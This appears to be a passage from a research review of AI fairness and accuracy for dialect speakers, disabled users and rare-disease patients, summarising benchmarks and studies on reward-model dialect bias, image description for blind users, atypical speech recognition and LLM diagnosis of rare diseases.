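Preference tuning could reduce the gap or widen it, depending on how reward models score AAL. Yang gave ten reward models each question in both AAL and mainstream English, followed by the same correct answer. A reward model that responded only to meaning would score the two versions equally. The average score was 0.43 higher for mainstream English on coding questions, but higher for AAL on logic (by 0.08) and planning (by 0.14). There was no significant difference in mathematics. These differences were all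 small compared with the ordinary spread of scores.

Yang reasonably concludes that reward models are too inconsistent to correct a gap left by pretraining, but the changes of sign may matter little in practice. Reward models learn by comparing answers to the same request, whereas Yang compared scores across two requests. If a reward model scores every answer to a question in AAL 0.4 lower, it still ranks those answers in the same order, and tuning will usually favour the same answer.

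Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested in *Rejected Dialects* whether reward models rank answers less accurately in African American Language (AAL). They took 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and used grammar and spelling rules to convert the requests and answers into AAL. They then measured how often each of 17 reward models gave the better answer the higher score. All 17 were less accurate in AAL, by four points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model gave the higher score to a refusal when the exchange was in mainstream English, but to the answer that gave a PIN when the request read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

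Mire and colleagues also compared reward models' scores for the same text in the two dialects. On machine-converted text, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. On human-written pairs, mostly tweets, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no clear difference.

The study therefore does not establish that reward models penalise AAL as people write it. The strong preference for mainstream English may be largely due to the converted text being unnatural, and the four-point drop in accuracy was also measured only on converted text. The human-written pairs are not a fair test either, because they are tweets with no request attached, unlike anything the reward models had trained on. Settling the question would take requests and answers written and judged by AAL speakers, and Mire and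 colleagues call for such a dataset. They also cite a 2024 study by Ryan and others that found preference tuning affects English dialects unequally.

### Stereotypes about dialect speakers

A model can answer a dialect speaker's question correctly and still judge the person unfairly, which an accuracy score would not reveal. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models for such judgments. More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect, such as Bavarian or Low German. The researchers paired 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects with standard German translations by GPT-4o, which a native speaker corrected.

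Each model was given two writers, one using a German dialect and one using standard German, and had to assign adjectives to them or make recommendations. One task was to send one writer to a careers stall for psychiatrists and the other to a stall for farmworkers. On decisions related to education, GPT-5 Mini made the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time when given only the writing samples. Larger models were generally more biased than smaller ones from the same family. Most models also reacted more strongly to dialect than to standard German with half its words distorted, so they were not simply treating dialect as bad spelling.

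Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing text written in it. Telling a model that a user speaks the dialect, even to help that user, could therefore bring out the stereotype.

Asking a model to choose between two people who differ only in dialect probably exaggerates the bias that most users experience. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 2,019 pairs of tweets. Models rated the African American Language tweets less favourably than the mainstream versions even when they saw one tweet at a time. The difference grew when they saw both together, and grew further when the tweets were labelled by dialect. A model makes such comparisons when it ranks job applicants' cover letters, but not when it chats with one person.

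Bias against African American Language (AAL) also appears in models developed outside the United States. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from several regions, including East Asia, the Middle East and Europe. Nine of them linked AAL with negative adjectives when judging a possible neighbour, and all ten did so when judging a possible roommate.

### Which dialect should a model answer in?

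Models that continue or edit a user's writing can also change its dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) split real AAL tweets in two, gave six open-weight models the first part, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the original AAL ending and to a version in mainstream English. All six models assigned a higher probability to the mainstream ending. This preference was strongest with grammar such as the double negative in "ain't nobody".

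When the researchers asked the models directly which ending was better, the results varied more. Phi-4 chose mainstream English 59.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 chose each about equally often, and Gemma-3 chose AAL 63.4% of the time. However, Gemma-3 chose AAL only 42.9% of the time on a separate set of tweets, so it may not be a real exception. The paper's title also overstates the evidence, because in the main tests the models chose between supplied endings rather than rewriting anyone's text.

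Deployed chatbots almost never reply in AAL. Kou and colleagues measured how closely replies match the user's dialect, on a scale where 0 means the replies do not vary with dialect and 1 means they vary as much as the requests do. Across five chatbots, the highest score for AAL was 0.009, while scores ranged from 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling and from 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. Lack of ability is not the main obstacle, since one open model produced AAL features at 57% of the rate found in real AAL text when asked to use the dialect, compared with about 1% by default.

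Researchers disagree about whether this default is a fault. Mire and colleagues argue that steering AAL speakers towards mainstream English treats white speech as the norm and AAL as deficient. All 17 reward models they tested scored mainstream replies higher, even when the request was in AAL, though this test also used converted text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* adds that replacing a user's words takes away that person's voice, and cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

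Speakers of African American Language (AAL) do not generally want AI models to reply in AAL in every situation. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans what a model should do in seven situations. Most favoured either mainstream English or a setting that lets the user switch, and mainstream English was more popular in formal situations. In another study, cited by Mire and colleagues, AAL speakers found an AAL chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English. Speakers of other dialects have similar reservations. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties, including Irish and Scottish English, compared two styles of reply and mostly preferred the less colloquial one. One Irish participant thought some of the colloquial language was inappropriate for written AI.

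Models trained to imitate dialect can also overuse it. When Kou and colleagues trained a small model on many examples that rewarded dialect replies, it began to use dialect features with people who had written in mainstream English. Its replies to users of Singlish, a colloquial variety of Singaporean English, contained up to nine times as many of the trained features as the users' own messages. Training on a more careful set of examples, which also penalised too much dialect, avoided most of this. Sandoval and colleagues found that Black American annotators did not consider AI-written AAL mocking or offensive, but the models that wrote it had worked from genuine examples.

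A switch that the user controls fits this evidence best. To match automatically, a model must infer the user's dialect, and perhaps race, from a few lines, and even a correct inference does not show which dialect the user wants in reply. The case for matching is stronger when a model completes the user's own sentences, but it still depends on the setting. Sandoval's participants were more open to automatic matching in text messages but preferred mainstream English for email. The survey was small and included nobody under 25 or over 64, so it provides no evidence about teenagers, who may feel differently.

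It helps to evaluate understanding and style separately. Nobody in this debate argues that a model should make more mistakes when a question is in AAL, so testers can compare accuracy across dialects without first agreeing on how the model should reply. Scoring style is harder. A benchmark that rewarded matching the user's dialect would penalise the replies in mainstream English that many of Sandoval's participants wanted at work, while one that rewarded mainstream English would penalise a model for using another dialect at the user's request.

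## Disabled users

The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Disability* (2023) estimates that 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability. Disabled people are therefore common as a group, but they are too varied for a single slice to reveal much. A blind user may need a photograph described, while a deaf user may need speech transcribed. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal blog, cites the view that disability is the most varied of the characteristics protected by the UK's Equality Act.

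Needs also differ among people with the same condition, and some of them conflict. One blind user may want every detail of a photograph, while another wants only the expiry date and has to listen to the full description to hear it. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that grade answers to blind users, counts both omitting visible information and adding irrelevant content as failures. A word-for-word transcript of someone who stutters may help a speech therapist, but the person who stutters probably wants the repetitions left out when dictating an email.

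### Describing images to blind users

*Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a report for the American Foundation for the Blind, analysed a 2025 survey of 1,735 US adults, 1,070 of them disabled. The sample included 290 blind or low-vision people who used AI to describe images or read printed text. About half of them did so every day, and 93% used it for reading.

Of these 290 people, 21% said an AI error had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. One had asked how to use a medicine that came in a tube, and the AI told them to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Another would have made serious mistakes on a tax return if a human had not checked the AI's reading of the forms. The survey does not show that the AI makes more errors for blind people. They use it far more often than sighted people do, so they have more chances to encounter an error, and they may use it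 more for medical and financial documents. They also cannot glance at the page to check, so the same error can do them more harm.

This difficulty in checking makes users' ratings a poor guide to accuracy. Disabled users, most of them blind or low-vision, were more likely than nondisabled users to call image descriptions "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%), but less likely to say the same of automatic captions (50% against 59%). *When Help Makes Things Up* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes the foundation's explanation that disabled people can detect errors in captions more easily than errors in descriptions.

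*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) checked the accuracy of an app built on GPT-4o. Twenty blind or low-vision people used the app for two weeks and asked it 626 follow-up questions about their photographs. The app's opening descriptions were nearly always accurate, averaging 2.9 out of 3, but 22.2% of its answers to questions were wrong, and it declined to answer another 10.8%. When the questions concerned text or graphics, 34.6% of answers contained invented details, including wrong medicine doses. Users were still fairly satisfied, rating the app 4.13 out of 5. A benchmark that scored only the opening description would have missed most of these errors.

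Photographs taken by blind people are also harder for models than the web images on which developers usually train and test them. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP, an older model that matches images to words and underlies many later systems. They used two collections of images from blind people, including one drawn from VizWiz, which holds photographs that blind people took with an app to ask questions about their surroundings. Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on these collections than on web images.

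Poor lighting, obstructed views and the objects in the pictures each explained part of the difference. When users filmed an object on its own, CLIP recognised everyday objects 58.9% of the time and objects used only by blind people, such as guide canes, 36.5%. Objects that assist blind people appeared 16 to 17 times less often than other objects in the captions of three large training sets. Larger training sets improved accuracy on both kinds of object but left the gap roughly constant.

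Newer models can identify nearly all household products in clear photographs, but they still struggle when the photographs are flawed. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,859 product photographs from VizWiz. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety. The table shows the percentage of correct captions for clear photographs and for those with flaws such as blur, bad framing or rotation.

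| Model | Clear | One flaw | Several flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5 | 82.8 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7 | 78.7 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1 | 55.7 | 36.1 |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8 | 48.3 | 27.8 |

Sighted researchers could identify every product in the set, so the information needed to identify them was there. Small errors can matter a great deal. One blind person told Garg and colleagues that an app had mistaken tinned pears for tinned peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic.

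Researchers often set flawed photographs aside as edge cases. Leaving them out of this set would raise GPT-4.1's overall score from 84% to 98.5%, although the size of the increase depends on the mix of photographs. Accuracy in daily life could be lower than these figures, because the set excludes photographs that even sighted people could not make out. It could also be higher, because most of the 86 blind or low-vision people Garg and colleagues surveyed take two or three photographs to get an answer.

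Video is harder still. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 761 videos, 530 from blind people and the rest staged. GPT-5 did best, scoring 62.9 out of 100 for answering questions, 51.7 for guiding a user through a task and 21.9 for warning of obstacles and other hazards without being asked. Some replies failed because the model assumed the user could see. For example, a model asked to help find an object might tell the user to pick it up. The scores are approximate because GPT-5 graded the answers to questions and the guidance, including its own. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

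### Recognising atypical speech

Speech recognition software produces captions, takes dictation and lets people control devices by voice. Testers usually score it by word error rate, the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate is high for many people with dysarthria, a group of disorders in which damage to nerves or muscles makes speech unclear. According to earlier studies cited in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), it often exceeds 30% for people with moderate dysarthria and 60% for people with severe dysarthria. Even a separate error rate for speakers with dysarthria is coarse, because the types of dysarthria distort speech in different ways.

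Recognition of dysarthric speech has improved greatly, but recognition of other speech has improved faster. Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for speakers with dysarthria and by a factor of five for other speakers, according to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025). If the rates had started at 60% and 20%, for example, they would have fallen to 20% and 4%. The gap would have narrowed from 40 percentage points to 16 but widened as a ratio, from 3:1 to 5:1.

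The Speech Accessibility Project collects recordings from people with speech disorders in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico. In its 2025 competition, 22 teams submitted valid systems for recognising such speech. Twelve had a lower word error rate than the baseline, an older version of OpenAI's Whisper, and 17 scored higher on preserving meaning. At least five therefore improved on the baseline in meaning but not in word error rate, which matters if the aim is for the speaker to be understood.

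Word error rate also counts all wrong words equally, including words nobody said. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Koenecke and others, which found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied false authority. Inventions were more common for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, especially when a recording contained long stretches without speech. Whisper predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, so it can continue with plausible text when the audio provides little information. Some people who stutter have long silent blocks and may face the same problem, but this evidence concerns aphasia.

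The word error rate is undefined for a recording with no speech, because it is calculated by dividing by the number of spoken words, which is zero. Testers can instead count how often the software produces any text for such recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech.

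The problem is at least partly fixable. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, invented no harmful text on the aphasia recordings that Koenecke and others had identified. It repeated itself on ten of them, but deleting words timed at less than a twentieth of a second removed the repetitions. The test covered only recordings on which Whisper had already failed, so it does not show how often CrisperWhisper invents text elsewhere.

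Another approach is to adapt the software to one speaker. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) cites work by Project Euphonia, a Google research project, which found that training on recordings of a single person can greatly reduce that person's word error rate. However, each user must first record many phrases, which may be hardest for the people who most need the software. The paper's own study of one user found that word error rate alone could not show whether the system was useful. The best test of software adapted this way is whether it works for its user, and an average over other speakers matters little.

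Poor speech recognition affects people who read captions as well as people who speak. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 13 of the 54 deaf or hard-of-hearing people who used automatic captions (24%) said an error had hurt them, compared with 4% of nondisabled caption users. One caption user complained that captions were very bad at transcribing the synthetic voices of some communication devices. When a deaf person uses captions to talk with someone who uses such a device, both depend on the captions transcribing a synthetic voice correctly, which few tests are likely to check.

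### Would proportionate data be enough?

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, argues that correcting undersampling by collecting data in proportion to the population would still fail disabled people. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, Treviranus (2024) imagines people's needs as dots on a target. Most dots cluster in the middle, where statistical predictions are accurate. Disabled people's needs lie towards the edge, far from the middle and from one another, so they don't form a second cluster that a system could learn from.

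Suppose, for example, that a voice assistant uses the length of a silence to judge whether a speaker has finished. If 95% of users rarely pause for more than a second in mid-sentence, while the rest pause for two to ten seconds, the cut-off with the fewest errors will be close to one second. A sample ten times larger with the same proportions would give the same cut-off, so the assistant would still interrupt the users who pause for longer.

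The argument is strongest for systems that apply one rule to everyone and weaker for those that can adapt, for example by learning how long a particular user pauses. GPT-4.1 identified 98.5% of products in clear photographs taken by blind people, and speech software can learn an unusual voice, so Treviranus goes too far in writing that conclusions from statistical analysis hold only for the average.

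The evidence does support the narrower claim that proportionate data are not enough. CLIP's accuracy gap for objects used by blind people stayed much the same as its training sets grew. Giving CLIP five example images of each object sometimes reduced the gap, and giving speech software recordings of one person's speech can also reduce its accuracy gap. Both methods give the system far more examples of a rare case than a proportionate sample would contain.

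Treviranus similarly argues that when an assessment adds up benefits and harms across all users, a large harm to a few disabled people can look insignificant beside a small benefit to the majority. The Inclusive Design Research Centre therefore recommends testing systems on people far from the average and reporting the worst-group score alongside the overall average. It also warns that separate figures for disabled people are not enough, because they are averages too.

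### What Canada's standard asks of evaluators

Treviranus chaired the committee that wrote *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025). Accessibility Standards Canada, a government body, released the standard on 3 December 2025, according to OCAD University, where the centre is based. The standard is voluntary, so it binds only organisations that choose to comply or must do so under another law or a contract.

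It adopts Treviranus's distinction between two problems. One is bias in the data, such as undersampling. The other is "statistical discrimination", the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average, which the standard says proportional representation cannot cure. For anyone evaluating an AI system, the main requirements are to:

- check that the system is about as accurate, reliable and robust for disabled people as for others, and tune it accordingly;
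- report results for disabled people separately;
- choose measures of accuracy that capture possible harms to people who are outliers in the data;
- pay disabled people or their organisations to test the system's accessibility before anyone uses it;
- keep monitoring the system's effects and maintain a public register of harms, barriers and contested decisions.

Organisations must work with disability organisations to set limits for unacceptable risk. Organisations must not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without informed consent and an equivalent alternative. The second rule allows for people who will remain outliers however good the data are.

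The register may be the most useful of these requirements for rare situations. A user's report could reveal the error with the tube of medicine even if no test included a similar case. But reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many successful uses went unreported, and blind users may not notice the errors that matter.

The standard requires separate results but does not specify which disabilities to separate, how many test cases each needs or how large a gap still counts as comparable performance. An organisation could arguably comply by publishing one figure for all disabled people, which would hide differences between them. Accessibility Standards Canada deliberately left out such technical detail because needs vary and the technology changes quickly, but it plans more precise guidance. Reporting on smaller groups would also create a privacy risk, since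 the standard warns that data about disability can easily identify people. For example, a published result for three employees with the same rare condition could expose all three.

### Independence and imperfect tools

AI can still benefit disabled people. Treviranus calls it "life changing" when it turns images, speech or sound into a form that someone can use. In an earlier study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, blind and low-vision users rated their satisfaction with an older captioning model at 2.76 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for GPT-4o. The descriptions also became more accurate, with the average score rising from 1.96 to 2.9 out of 3.

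The alternative to AI is often asking another person, which has its own drawbacks. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes a prototype that gives spoken directions to help blind sellers centre a product in a photograph. One user had relied on parents to check each picture and now felt able to work alone. Only four people tried the prototype, but larger surveys also show that many people value privacy from other people. In a survey by Garg and colleagues, more than half of the respondents would mostly or only use AI when personal privacy mattered most. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 60% of people who used AI descriptions would choose AI over a human to read sensitive material if the tool did not save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled users would do so if the tool shared the images with a technology company.

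A fair test should therefore compare a tool with what its user would otherwise do, which might be waiting for a relative, calling a volunteer or going without. An app that sometimes misreads labels may be a great help for choosing soup but dangerous for taking medicine. Many blind people already make this distinction. In Garg and colleagues' survey, about two-thirds relied mostly or entirely on AI to read food labels, while 53.5% leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. Yet more than 45% relied mainly on AI for medicine labels. To decide when that is sensible, blind users need to know how often an app misreads medicine labels in photographs like their own.

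## Rare diseases

In European usage, a disease is rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. Doctors have described more than 7,000 such diseases, which together affect over 300 million people, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Patients wait an average of four to eight years for a diagnosis, partly because few doctors have seen their disease. Most research on AI and rare diseases therefore tests diagnosis. A model receives a description of a patient and lists the most likely diseases. Researchers then count how often the right one comes first.

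Rare diseases are the best-catalogued part of the long tail, and nobody has a comparable list of legal disputes or mental-health emergencies. Orphanet, a European database, has 10,892 entries. Totals vary between lists because some count each genetic form of a condition as a separate disease. Bardet-Biedl syndrome, for example, can arise from faults in at least 22 genes. Many Orphanet entries name the responsible genes and list symptoms using the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of about 19,000 signs and symptoms.

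### What a full list makes possible

With a full list of rare diseases, such as Orphanet's, testers can count the diseases that a benchmark leaves out instead of estimating them. For example, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, used 5,213 published cases, but these span only 378 diseases, equal to about 3.5% of the entries in Orphanet. The percentage would be different if diseases were weighted by number of patients, because one rare disease can affect millions of people worldwide and another only a few dozen.

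Researchers can also test a model on every entry in a rare disease database. In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the main symptoms and causal genes of all 10,892 Orphanet entries. The two commercial models were GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025).

The study compared each model's symptoms with the curated ones using the Jaccard index, which is the number of symptoms on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists would score 1. If Orphanet gives 15 symptoms for a disease and a model gives 10, two of which match, the lists contain 23 different symptoms between them and the score is 2/23, or about 0.09. The median score was below 0.10 for all six models.

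This is a harsh measure. A model that named only five symptoms, all correct, would score 5/15, or 0.33. One that wrote "seizures" where the catalogue has "focal seizures" would get no credit for it. On a second measure, which gives partial credit for related terms, the commercial models scored about 0.55 and the open-weight models about 0.40. The models also did better on genes, probably because a gene has one standard symbol while people can describe a symptom in many ways. Claude recovered a median of 64% of the curated genes and GPT-4o 61%, though every model also named genes that the catalogue does not link to the disease.

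Orphanet's catalogue is also incomplete, since only 4,281 of its entries list symptoms. Groza and colleagues reviewed 130 symptoms that the commercial models had added in parts of the body for which Orphanet listed none. Published case reports supported 42.3% of them, another 27.0% were already in a second database, and the remaining 30.7% were wrong. A model can therefore be marked wrong for a correct answer about a disease that curators have not finished describing.

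Listing a disease's symptoms is also a different task from recognising the disease in a patient. Groza and colleagues found that LIRICAL, an established program that ranks diseases by how well they fit a patient, performed as well with Claude's symptom lists as with Orphanet's. But when they gave patients' symptoms directly to the models, the share of cases in which a model's first ten guesses included the right disease rarely exceeded 10%. The models held more knowledge than they could use when asked, as with the Wikipedia facts that models had stored but could not recall.

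### Telling rarity from difficulty

Groza and colleagues found no meaningful link between how common a disease is and how well the models' symptom lists matched the catalogue. They take this as evidence against the idea that models just reflect how often the web mentions something. But they measured how common each disease is among people, not how often it appears in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant training documents and found that models' accuracy depended heavily on the number.

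Another comparison seems to show that rarity has a large effect. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four models in use in early 2025. It used 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. Each model made a first guess from the patient's history and a final diagnosis after seeing test results. The table shows the percentage of cases each model got right.

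| Model | COPD, first guess | COPD, final | Polychondritis, first guess | Polychondritis, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 35.7 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 32.1 | 71.4 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89.3 | 82.1 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 10.7 | 25.0 |

Comparing two diseases cannot show that rarity causes this gap, because the diseases differ in other ways too. Wang and colleagues chose relapsing polychondritis because diagnosing it means connecting signs from several organs, whereas COPD mainly affects the lungs. Scores might have been just as low for a common disease with equally scattered signs, and high for a rare disease with one unmistakable sign.

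Their analysis suggests that difficulty contributed heavily to the errors. They identified 61 errors in the wrong final diagnoses of polychondritis. In 21, the model ignored negative findings, such as a test result that ruled a disease out. It noticed signs of the rare disease but chose a more common one in only nine. To separate the effects of rarity and difficulty, a test would need many common and rare diseases, with simple and complex examples of each.

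Orphanet's figures on how common each disease is make such tests easier to design. Nguyen and colleagues used them to compare existing benchmarks. Models working alone tended to do worse on benchmarks with a higher share of ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in a million. Accuracy was about six points lower for each additional ten percentage points of ultra-rare diseases. But benchmarks evidently differ in more than rarity. In two of them, about 30% of the diseases were ultra-rare, yet the best models scored 32–46% on one and 16–20% on the other, which had only one case of each disease.

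These differences make a single overall accuracy figure almost meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues pooled results from 15 studies, mostly of GPT-4-generation models, and found that the models ranked the right disease first in 43.3% of cases. They describe this figure as a summary of very different tests, not a prediction of performance in clinics. They rated every result at high risk of bias, most often because the models might have seen the test cases in training.

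A lack of data seems to matter for at least some systems. Nguyen and colleagues cite MINT, a small model trained to diagnose particular diseases. On outside cases, it was right 47.6% of the time for diseases in its training set and 7.0% for others. The diseases in the training set may also have been easier to diagnose, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### How the patient is described

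In 2024, specialised software was still better than language models at diagnosing rare genetic diseases from lists of symptoms. Reese and colleagues compared seven models with Exomiser, a program used by many diagnostic laboratories that matches a patient's coded symptoms to those recorded for each disease. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, against 23.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the models. It ranked the right disease in the top ten in 58.5% of cases, against 36.8% for o1-preview. The researchers used software to match the answers to a standard list of diseases, which avoided arguments over whether a differently worded diagnosis was correct.

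The test suited Exomiser, which several of the researchers had helped to develop, because it described each patient in the standard symptom terms that Exomiser needs. A language model can also read a doctor's notes, which can greatly improve its diagnoses. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their model, RaDaR, on patients at a Beijing hospital. RaDaR had the right disease among its first five guesses for 66.9% of patients when given their full records, and for 35.1% when given only the symptom terms extracted from those records.

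RaDaR also did slightly better than the older tools on Reese and colleagues' cases. It included the right disease in its first five guesses for 48.2% of them. Its lead over Exomiser is probably small, because Exomiser reached 46.3% with only three guesses in the original study.

Published cases are often typical and well described, so they may be easier for models than those of ordinary hospital patients. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test from the records of 145 hospital patients. They used software to search doctors' notes for rare diseases, and four medical students checked what it found. They could not rely on the hospital's diagnosis codes because more than half of Orphanet's diseases have no direct equivalent in that coding system.

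These patients had an average of 128 recorded symptoms and other findings, compared with 16 in Reese and colleagues' cases. Many of these findings presumably had nothing to do with the rare disease. The best of five open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B from late 2024, ranked the right disease first in 20.3% of cases and in its top ten in 40.1%. Models succeeded more often when a patient's symptoms resembled the documented pattern, so patients with unusual forms of a rare disease are at a further disadvantage. The test included no commercial models, which might have done better.

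The language of the case description affected diagnostic accuracy less than research on low-resource languages might suggest. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,917 cases in ten languages by putting expert translations of symptom terms into fixed templates. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ranked the right disease first in 19.9% of cases in English. In the other nine languages, the figure ranged from 16.9% (Japanese) to 20.6%.

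However, each of these languages accounts for at least about 1% of the pages in Common Crawl, roughly a hundred times Tagalog's share. Each also has an extensive expert translation of the symptom vocabulary, which the researchers needed to build the test. They prompted the model to answer in English, so the main test did not measure whether the model could explain a diagnosis in the patient's language.

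Most people who ask a chatbot about their health don't use standard symptom terms or a doctor's notes. In *Can Large Language Models Diagnose Primary Immunodeficiency from Patient-Described Symptoms?*, Reteig, Woloshin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on descriptions from interviews with 21 people who have primary immunodeficiency, a group of disorders in which part of the immune system is missing or works poorly. The model, from late 2025, recognised the condition in only seven cases (33%), although it raised the possibility of an immune problem in 17. In the team's earlier work, the older GPT-4o recognised it in 96% of cases from histories written by doctors.

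The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but the newer model would normally do better. The difference therefore more likely comes from how the cases were described. Doctors use medical terms, and a doctor who writes up a history after the diagnosis may also know which details to include. A benchmark based on doctors' write-ups could greatly overstate how well a chatbot serves patients who are still looking for a diagnosis.

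### Newer models and outside evidence

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores much higher than the 2024 models, although on different cases. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 8,567 cases. GPT-5 ranked the right disease first in 57.1% of cases with the information available at a first visit, and in 81.0% once it also had laboratory and imaging results, a gain of about 24 points. The team's own system, also called RareLens, learns how to combine the answers of several models. It reached 65.5% and 88.4%, seven to eight points higher than GPT-5. Many of the cases came from published reports, so GPT-5 may have seen some of them in training.

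A smaller test from July 2026, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, covered 40 diseases. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, each diagnosed 36 correctly (90%), while DeepSeek-V3.2 diagnosed 27 (67.5%). The result is encouraging, but 40 diseases are a very small share of known rare diseases.

A model can also use search to supplement what it learned in training. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) describes DeepRare, in which a language model directs more than 40 specialised tools. DeepRare converts a patient's description into standard symptom terms, then searches medical literature and databases of similar cases. It uses this evidence to draft a list of possible diseases, then looks for further evidence for or against each one. If the evidence supports none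 of them, it searches again.

In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in February 2026, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 57.2% of cases on average across its tests. The next best method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning, reached 33.4%. Most of the improvement came from the tools and the repeated checking. On five public datasets, GPT-4o scored 26.1% alone and 54.7% as the model running DeepRare. For 168 patients at a Shanghai hospital, adding gene sequencing results raised DeepRare's accuracy from 39.9% to 69.1%, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser with the same information.

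Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five doctors, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. On 163 cases from the same hospital, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64.4% of them, and the doctors did so in 54.6% on average. The doctors could search the internet but could not use AI tools. Because the cases came from private hospital records, the models are unlikely to have been trained on them.

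But the doctors had to work from the same extracted symptom terms as DeepRare. They could not examine the patients, ask them questions or read their full notes. The researchers had also dropped 37 of the original 200 cases because the doctors judged the information insufficient. The comparison shows that DeepRare is better than these specialists at diagnosing from a list of symptoms, which is only part of a doctor's work.

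Specialists reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare's first five diagnoses did not include the right disease, and found a factual error in its reasoning in only 2.5% of them. In 41%, the system had given too much weight to some symptoms and too little to others, and in 38.5% it had chosen a disease that looks almost the same as the right one. More text about each disease might not prevent these more common mistakes, and only a genetic test can distinguish some near-identical diseases.

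### Training cases made from the catalogue

Developers can also use a catalogue to create synthetic cases of diseases with too few real ones. For RaDaR, Chen and colleagues drew sets of symptoms from Orphanet and the Human Phenotype Ontology and had language models turn each set into a realistic patient history. They trained RaDaR on 104,666 of these synthetic cases and 49,170 real ones.

Synthetic cases helped most with diseases that had the fewest real cases. Real cases covered 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and synthetic cases raised this to 32.8%. In an experiment with a smaller model, synthetic cases improved accuracy on these diseases by 7.3 percentage points. A model trained only on synthetic cases was about as accurate overall as one trained only on real cases (39.1% compared with 37.6%).

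This method still depends on someone having described the disease. Nearly 2,000 diseases had no training cases because the databases did not record their symptoms. Synthetic cases also reproduce the documented pattern of a disease, so they may not help much with patients whose symptoms differ from it.

Chen and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to see whether RaDaR helped doctors. They enrolled 84 doctors from 28 hospitals, of whom 76 finished. Each diagnosed five written cases from their own specialty, first without help and then with internet search, either alone or alongside RaDaR. Without help, the two groups were right in 11.5% and 13.3% of cases. Doctors with search alone were then right in 28.0% of cases, and those who also had RaDaR were right in 49.4%. Both groups took just under four minutes per case.

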